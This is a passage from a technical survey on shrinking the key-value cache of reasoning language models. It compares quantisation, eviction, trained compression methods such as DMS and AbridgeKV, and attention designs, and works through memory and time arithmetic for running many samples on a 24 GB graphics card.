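Li's reimplementation of ThinKV scored 12.3 points below BreadthKV on average and produced more runaway traces. Part of the gap may come from the reimplementation itself, because no code was public and Li had to fill in missing details.

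Ramachandran and colleagues also disagree with the other studies about trace length. They found that quantisation alone made traces up to 5.1 times as long, while eviction with R-KV did not lengthen them when tested with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems. With other models on mathematics, R-KV lengthened traces by 39 to 79%. The effect evidently depends on the model and task, so neither kind of compression is safe without a check.

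Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RDKV*, treat deletion as storage at zero bits. Their method gives each token's value vector, and each channel of the keys, a precision of 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits. It minimises

Σ *w* × σ × 2^(−*b*)

within a total number of bits. Here *w* measures how much attention depends on the item and σ how hard it is to round. Before rounding to the available precisions, the best solution gives an item one bit less each time *w* × σ halves, and deletes the item when the result reaches zero.

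Zhang and colleagues designed RDKV to compress a long prompt once, before decoding, and tested it on long documents. Li corrected an error in how the code rounded keys, then ran RDKV's experimental mode for compressing during generation. This mode was 1.0 point less accurate than BreadthKV, a difference within the margin of error, and used 27% more memory-time. So far, using a separate precision for every item has not been shown to work better for long reasoning than using one well-chosen precision for all.

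### Why single-sample accuracy is not enough

Most of these studies report pass@1, the share of single samples that are correct. Li, Ramachandran and colleagues, and *AbridgeKV* all use it for their main results, usually averaged over eight samples. Kim and colleagues tested majority voting only with an uncompressed cache. But a user who compresses the cache to run more samples needs to know whether the larger vote is more accurate than the smaller, uncompressed one that fits in the same memory.

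Pass@1 can't settle that. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time with a full cache and always makes the same mistake otherwise. Four full-cache samples then win the vote 65% of the time. Compression makes room for 28 samples but lowers pass@1 to 30%. This could happen in two ways:

- Half of the traces run away and give no answer, and the rest are as accurate as before. About 14 samples vote, and they choose the right answer about 77% of the time.
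- All the traces finish, but half of the correct ones now end in the usual mistake. The vote then succeeds only about 1% of the time.

On Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 74 to 98% of the wrong AIME answers under eviction were runaway traces, which is closer to the less harmful case. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by contrast, the traces that finished at the 512-token budget were correct 21.9% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the full cache on the same problems. A high runaway rate also leaves few answers to vote on. If 91% of traces run away, 28 samples yield only two or three answers.

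### Checking a compressed run

A user can check a compressed cache against an uncompressed one before relying on it:

1. Collect at least a few dozen questions with known answers from the actual task, and set aside any that helped choose the compression settings.
2. Run them with an uncompressed cache, in several rounds if necessary. Keep the model, weights, prompt, temperature and length limit the same as in the planned run, and let traces end naturally.
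3. Run the same questions with the compressed cache and the intended N.
4. Divide the average trace length by the uncompressed average. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* uses a ratio of this kind for models with low-precision weights. A ratio of 1.4 means 40% more decoding steps, which the plan has to include.
5. Compare the share of traces that reach the limit. If it rises sharply, try a larger budget, or more tokens at lower precision, before raising the limit.
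6. Compare accuracy with the rule that will pick the answer. For voting in the running example, set 28 samples with a 4,096-token budget against four with a full cache, or eight with an 8-bit cache. With unit tests, compare the share of questions on which at least one sample passes.
7. Compare the total time as well. If the uncompressed run can finish more rounds in the time the compressed run takes, count those extra samples in its favour.

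A few dozen questions would easily show the share of runaway traces rising from 10% to 40%, but a user would need several hundred to detect a two-point loss in accuracy. In *AbridgeKV*'s experiments, with eight samples per problem, the 95% margin on a difference in accuracy was about 5 points for 30 problems and 1.5 points for 446.

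## Models built or trained to keep a smaller cache

Quantisation and eviction change the cache of a model that learned to reason with every earlier token available at full precision. Developers can also train a model to work with a smaller cache, either by briefly retraining an existing model or by choosing a different kind of attention before training begins. In both cases, the model the user downloads already needs less memory per sample.

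### Dynamic Memory Sparsification

Łańcucki and colleagues, from Nvidia and the University of Edinburgh, developed Dynamic Memory Sparsification (DMS), which teaches a model to choose the tokens it will drop. Each key-value head makes its own choices:

1. When a new token arrives, the head calculates one number from the token's internal vector and rounds it to a yes or no, which settles whether the token will be dropped.
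2. A token marked for dropping stays in the cache for another 256 tokens. Later tokens can still attend to it during this time and take what they need into their own keys and values.
3. The head then deletes the marked token, and a new one can take its place in memory.
4. An unmarked token stays until the trace ends.

The delay is essential, because in tests on a small Llama model, accuracy on GSM8K fell rapidly when heads dropped tokens immediately. With a delay of just 16 tokens and a quarter of the cache, the model scored 42.3%, compared with 47.0% for the full cache and 14.7% for H2O, the untrained rule based on total attention.

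During training, the decision to drop a token is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how completely the token is hidden from later ones, because training can't gradually adjust a strict yes or no. The retrained copy learns to reproduce the original model's next-token probabilities. Training penalizes the copy whenever it drops fewer tokens than a target, which rises steadily until the cache is an eighth of its original size. The target covers all heads together, so some heads end up keeping far more tokens than others.

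According to the paper's summary, training for 8-fold compression takes 1,000 steps, though its reasoning models took 700. A preparatory stage of 2,000 steps comes first, freeing one number in each group of query heads to indicate whether to drop a token. An older method by some of the same researchers, which merges tokens instead of dropping them, needed 44,000 steps.

For the 32-billion-parameter model, one step took about 18 seconds on 256 H100s, so the 700 main steps use roughly 900 GPU-hours. A model developer can easily supply that much compute, but a person with a single graphics card has to find a model that someone else has retrained.

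### Accuracy at an equal cache budget

Łańcucki and colleagues measured single-sample accuracy and also tested whether the memory saved by compression could be used to get a better final answer. They used DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and varied the maximum length, the number of traces and the compression ratio. For each combination, they recorded the total number of cached tokens read over all steps and the largest number held in memory at once. They then compared the best accuracy each method reached at a given value of each measure.

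When both models read the same amount of cache, the 32B model with DMS beat the original by an average of 9.1 points on AIME 2024, 7.6 on GPQA-Diamond and 9.6 on LiveCodeBench. Across all three model sizes, the average gains on these benchmarks were 11.5, 5.5 and 8.3 points. The gain was 2.3 points on MATH-500, where even small budgets gave high scores. The results were similar at equal peak memory.

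The compressed model is slightly worse at reasoning, so the gain comes from generating more tokens within the budget. The table compares single traces of the same maximum length from the 7B model.

| Benchmark | Full cache | 4-fold compression | 8-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.5% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
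| LiveCodeBench | 35.9% | 34.4% | 33.4% |

The 1.5B model lost more at 8-fold compression, including 6.7 points on AIME and 5.2 on GPQA-Diamond.

On most tasks, the best settings used both longer traces and more of them. Łańcucki and colleagues don't say how much each contributed to the gain, so a user can't tell from the results whether to use the saved memory for longer traces or for more samples. On LiveCodeBench, a problem counts as solved if any of the traces passes the tests, so the score applies only to users with reliable tests.

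The cost measure favours compression somewhat because it leaves out the weights. This omission makes little difference on a server with hundreds of samples, where reading the cache takes most of the time. On a 24 GB card, reading the weights takes a larger share of the time, and compressing the cache doesn't make that step faster.

Compression may also make single facts harder to retrieve. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with 4-fold compression on 4,096-token texts could find a sentence in a document of that length 96.8% of the time. At 8,192 tokens, it succeeded 12.2% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the original model. The reasoning models were trained on 8,192-token texts and still did well at 32,000 tokens, so this weakness may matter more for looking things up than for mathematics.

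If Qwen3-8B compressed equally well, a 30,000-token trace would keep about 4,000 tokens in the cache, including those waiting for deletion. That is 0.55 GiB, so the 24 GB card would hold 30 full traces with 4-bit weights or 24 with 8-bit weights. Sixteen traces with 4-bit weights would take at least 5.5 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for the full cache. The memory per sample is close to that of the 4,096-token budget in the section on discarding tokens, but here the cache keeps growing, at an eighth of the usual rate. DMS compressed less than its target ratio early in the trace and more after 10,000 tokens, which suits long reasoning.

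### Prefix Sliding with reinforcement learning

A model can also learn to reason within a fixed window. Prefix Sliding, a method from Muennighoff and colleagues, keeps only the prompt and the latest few thousand tokens. It can be applied without training, but they also used it during reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems with known answers and is updated to make the tokens of successful traces more likely.

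Training on a trace of 100,000 tokens can also exhaust memory, because the training software has to process the trace again and store intermediate results for every token. A sliding window of 2,048 tokens let the team pass only the last 8,192 tokens of the trace to the software and train on the final 2,048. Text before those 8,192 tokens has little influence on the final 2,048, because in practice information carries forward only about one and a half windows through the layers.

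In the main comparison, both versions had nearly the same memory. The full-attention version could write at most 8,192 tokens, while the other had a window of 8,192 tokens and could keep writing beyond that. The windowed version produced much longer traces and earned higher rewards.

This test is fair when memory is fixed, but it doesn't show that a window improves reasoning. At the same trace length, a 7-billion-parameter model performed about equally well with an 8,192-token window and with full attention. The advantage therefore comes from being able to continue after a full cache would run out of space. A limit of 8,192 tokens is also short by current standards, and a user with room for 30,000 would benefit less.

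The experiments didn't settle whether training removes the need for a much larger window on code. Muennighoff and colleagues expect that a trained model would learn to keep related code closer together, but they haven't tested this. The model also still can't read a file larger than the window in one pass, which matters for agents.

In the running example, an 8,192-token window takes 1.1 GiB per sample, so 14 samples fit with 4-bit weights. They would still fit if each wrote 100,000 tokens, though generating those tokens would take at least 37 minutes at a memory bandwidth of 1,000 GB/s.

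### AbridgeKV

Dropping a token from the cache loses any information that later tokens haven't already picked up from it. *AbridgeKV*, the October 2026 paper whose tests of R-KV appeared in the previous section, trains a model to write a compact summary into the cache before tokens are dropped. The summary consists of keys and values, and the reasoning trace remains ordinary, readable text.

The method works in blocks of 512 tokens:

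1. The model writes a block normally, with full access to the prompt and to the block's own tokens.
2. The software then runs 256 *pause tokens* through the model in a single pass. These are artificial tokens that produce no text, but they can attend to the whole block.
3. Each layer keeps the keys and values of some pause tokens, 128 on average, and frees the memory of the original 512.
4. Later tokens attend to what the pause tokens stored.

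Training uses only the ordinary next-token prediction objective. Later blocks receive information from earlier ones only through the pause tokens, so improving the predictions requires those tokens to summarize the earlier blocks better.

Two design choices account for much of the result. First, the pause tokens take positions spread through the block they replace, so the summary is about as far from later tokens as the original text was. Placing the pause tokens after the block lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. Second, the team divided the memory unequally among layers. They halved the summary in one layer at a time and measured how much the predictions worsened. The six most important layers received 256 entries per block, and the twelve least important received 64. This recovered 1.6 points compared with an equal division.

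On the 446 competition problems, *AbridgeKV* scored 43.0% and an identically trained model with a full cache scored 43.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Its traces were no longer than those of the full-cache model, so extra tokens didn't cancel the memory saving as they had with R-KV. The cache for each sample averaged 369 MiB over a whole generation, compared with 1,277 MiB for the full cache.

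Keeping half of the cache did not significantly change accuracy, and keeping an eighth lowered it by 4.4 points with equal division. LightThinker, an earlier method that compresses each paragraph as the model finishes it, scored 10.5 points below the full cache after retraining on the same data. Its paragraphs averaged 53 tokens, so its reasoning was compressed about ten times as often.

To see what the summaries contain, the team inserted a random four-digit value into a block and asked the model for it up to eight blocks later. The model recalled the value in 73% of cases, compared with 98% with a full cache, and the rate didn't fall with distance. The loss matters for tasks that depend on exact numbers stated once, although random deletion did worse in a similar test.

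On an H100 full of requests, the compressed model finished a problem 3.2 times as fast as the model with the full cache. The gain is smaller with fewer samples. For 16,000-token sequences, the compressed model's throughput was 2.43 times that of the full-cache model with 32 samples at once, 1.38 times with 8 and 1.05 times with one. The gain on a small GPU would be nearer the middle of this range.

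All the AbridgeKV results come from a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned on about 2 billion tokens of mathematical solutions. The only evidence outside mathematics is a small trial on code. A released reasoning model such as Qwen3-8B has had further training, including reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that AbridgeKV can be added without losing some of its reasoning ability. If the method did work on Qwen3-8B, whose cache takes as much memory per token as the 4B model's, then with 4-bit weights 15 full traces would fit instead of four.

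A related method stores information from deleted tokens in a small set of weights that changes as the model writes. *Training Large Reasoning Models Efficiently via Progressive Thought Encoding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with this method, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 43.3% of AIME 2025 questions at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 26.7% after training with a plain sliding window. But these traces had at most 3,072 tokens, about a tenth of the length in the running example.

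### What each kind of attention does to the size formula

A designer who starts from scratch can change the terms of the size formula directly. One trace takes up

cache = layers that store entries × entries per layer × numbers per entry × bytes per number

In Qwen3-8B, each of the 36 layers stores one entry per token, and each entry has 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers of 2 bytes. Grouped-query attention has already reduced the count of numbers per entry. Other designs reduce that count further, or reduce the number of entries or the bytes per number.

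*Sliding-window layers* attend only to the most recent tokens, often a few hundred or a few thousand, so their cache stops growing once it reaches the window's length. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS alternate them with layers that attend to all earlier tokens, because the model would otherwise lose access to the question once its chain of thought outgrew the window.

*Latent attention* stores one short vector per token instead of separate keys and values for every head. Learned matrices in each layer recover the keys and values from this vector. If Qwen3-8B stored a vector of 512 numbers, each cache entry would be a quarter of its current size.

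*Linear attention* removes the list of entries altogether. Each head keeps a single table of numbers, its state S, and updates it for every token:

S(*t*) = S(*t* − 1) + value(*t*) × key(*t*)ᵀ

output(*t*) = S(*t*) × query(*t*)

The state is the same size after 30,000 tokens as after one. With 32 heads, each holding 128 × 128 numbers of 2 bytes, it takes 1 MiB per layer, as much as Qwen3-8B's cache for 256 tokens in one layer. But the state mixes all past tokens together, so new information can blur the old. Gated DeltaNet, a refined version, lets old content fade and corrects what is stored under a key instead of just adding to it. State-space layers also keep a fixed-size state, but with different update rules.

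*Hybrid models* combine such layers with a smaller number of full-attention layers, which can still look up individual tokens. One example is Olmicro, a family of small models that the Allen Institute for AI released in December 2026. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) lists Gated DeltaNet among Olmicro's features. These are base models, so they would need further training for long reasoning.

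*Sharing between layers* lets several layers read the same stored entries, each with its own queries. Only the layers that write entries count in the formula.

The table applies one change at a time to a model with the shape of Qwen3-8B and 4-bit weights, assuming the weights stay the same size.

| Design | Growth per token (KiB) | One full trace (GiB) | Full traces on a 24 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
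| Qwen3-8B as released | 144 | 4.12 | 4 |
| 128-token window in half of the layers | 72 | 2.07 | 8 |
| Linear attention in three quarters of the layers | 36 | 1.06 | 15 |
| Latent vector of 512 numbers in every layer | 36 | 1.03 | 16 |
| One cache for every four layers | 36 | 1.03 | 16 |

Users can't switch these designs on in an existing model, because the weights have to be trained for them. Many of the savings multiply, so a model with both the latent vector and the shared caches would need a sixteenth of the memory, and lower precision would reduce it further.

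### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek combined several of these savings in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the previous model's cache at roughly 2% of what a design with eight key-value heads and 16-bit numbers would need. According to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), the new model needs 890 MB for a million tokens, compared with 3.4 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 68.6 GB for DeepSeek-V3 from 2024.

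DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), confirms the figure of 890 bytes per token, and the published settings lead to the same number:

- The model has 40 layers, but only four write entries that cover the whole text. The others reuse those entries or, in the case of the first two layers, have only a sliding window.
- Three of the four combine every two tokens into one entry, and the fourth stores one entry per token. That makes 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 entries per token.
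- Each entry has a vector of 512 numbers, which takes 288 bytes at 4 bits including scales.
- Each entry also has a small key of 128 numbers, which takes 68 bytes if it has one byte of scale for every 32 numbers. The model uses these keys to find the entries worth attending to.

DeepSeek's model stores 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token. Qwen3-8B stores 147,456, about 166 times as much. DeepSeek's model also keeps a window of the latest 128 tokens at 8 bits in every layer, which adds roughly 3 MB per sample regardless of trace length. A 30,000-token trace therefore takes about 30 MB in DeepSeek's model and 4.4 GB in Qwen3-8B.

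The model also reads only a limited part of the cache, with each of the 38 global-attention layers selecting at most 512 entries per token. The arithmetic for one new token rises by only a quarter when the text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

DeepSeek rounded the cache to 4 bits during the later stages of training, so the weights could adapt, and reports only a marginal loss. It kept the sliding windows at 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding. Rounding the cache of a finished model usually lowers scores on long reasoning by a few points.

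The paper gives less evidence on how the smaller cache as a whole affects accuracy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash performs better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it is also much larger and has newer training data, which could hide a loss of accuracy from the cache design.

The model's weights are far too large for a 24 GB card. Its main network has 552 billion parameters, which take 276 GB at 4 bits and would fill eleven such cards even without the cache. Another 196 billion parameters are in lookup tables, which can stay in main memory. A workstation with 512 GB of unified memory could hold all the weights at 4 bits, with space left for thousands of traces, so the cache would no longer limit the number of samples.

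Speed would limit parallel sampling in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Each token uses 6 of 384 experts, plus one that every token shares, so a single sample needs only 16 billion parameters per step. But parallel samples usually need different experts. If the choices are independent, 16 samples use about 86 of the 384 in each layer, and a step has to read about 129 billion parameters, eight times as many as for one sample. Running 16 together therefore only doubles the number of tokens per second. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, one read of the weights serves all 16 samples.

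### The running example with current small models

Reasoning models for local use have also grown. NVIDIA's *Frontier Reasoning Reaches the Edge* recommends two for its Jetson computers: Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. Qwen4-35B-A3B is newer still, and its name indicates 35 billion parameters with 3 billion in use. Alibaba's Qwen team released it on 4 December 2026, according to *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a blog that appears to be written by a language model.

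At 4.5 bits per parameter, including scales, the weights of these models leave 4 to 8 GiB of the 24 GB card for caches. The number of traces that fit depends on the attention design, so the table uses two 40-layer layouts, which are illustrative and not the models' published settings. The ordinary layout has full attention in every layer, with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, and stores 160 KiB per token. The hybrid layout has full attention in 10 layers, with 2 key-value heads of 256 numbers each, and stores 20 KiB per token plus a 1 MiB state in each of the other 30 layers.

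| Model | Weights (GiB) | Left for caches (GiB) | Full traces, ordinary layout | Full traces, hybrid layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.1 | 8.4 | 1 | 13 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 15.7 | 6.8 | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 18.3 | 4.2 | 0 | 6 |

With the hybrid layout, this card can hold more full traces from even the largest of these models than from Qwen3-8B. Models of this size would be nearly useless for parallel sampling on the card if they used the ordinary layout.

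A user can replace these assumptions with real figures by putting the numbers of full-attention layers and key-value heads, and the head dimension, from the model's configuration file into the formula. Four full traces fit only if the cache takes no more than 73 KiB per token for Qwen3.8-27B, 59 KiB for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 36 KiB for Qwen4-35B-A3B.

A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. Unless the passes share their entries, each pass adds its own keys and values, and the cache can be several times as large as an estimate based on the number of layers. Constantin (2026) describes an open-weight looped model from Thinking Machines in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*.

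Once the cache is small, the weights become the main limit, both in memory and in time. If Qwen3.8-27B had the hybrid layout, 16 full traces would need two rounds and at least 18 minutes at 1,000 GB/s, with about five sixths of that time spent reading the weights. Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache needs 30 minutes for the same number of traces, although it has less than a third of the parameters. An 8-bit cache would hardly change the larger model's time per round, but it would let all 16 traces run in one round, cutting the total to about 9 minutes.

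Methods that reduce weight reads also help more at this point. NVIDIA reports that combining 4-bit weights with speculative decoding raised decoding throughput on Jetson to as much as 6.28 times the baseline. Speculative decoding helps less, though, when parallel samples already use the compute that would otherwise be idle.

The number of samples that fit in memory matters less for a mixture-of-experts model than for a dense one, because running the samples a few at a time slows it much less. One sample of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning reads about 1.7 GB of weights per step, while eleven together might need nearly all the experts, or close to 17 GB. In that worst case, with the hybrid layout, running eleven together would generate only about 8% more tokens per second than running one alone. The true gain depends on how many experts the samples share and is probably larger. Even so, memory bandwidth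 limits the best-of-N budget before memory capacity does.
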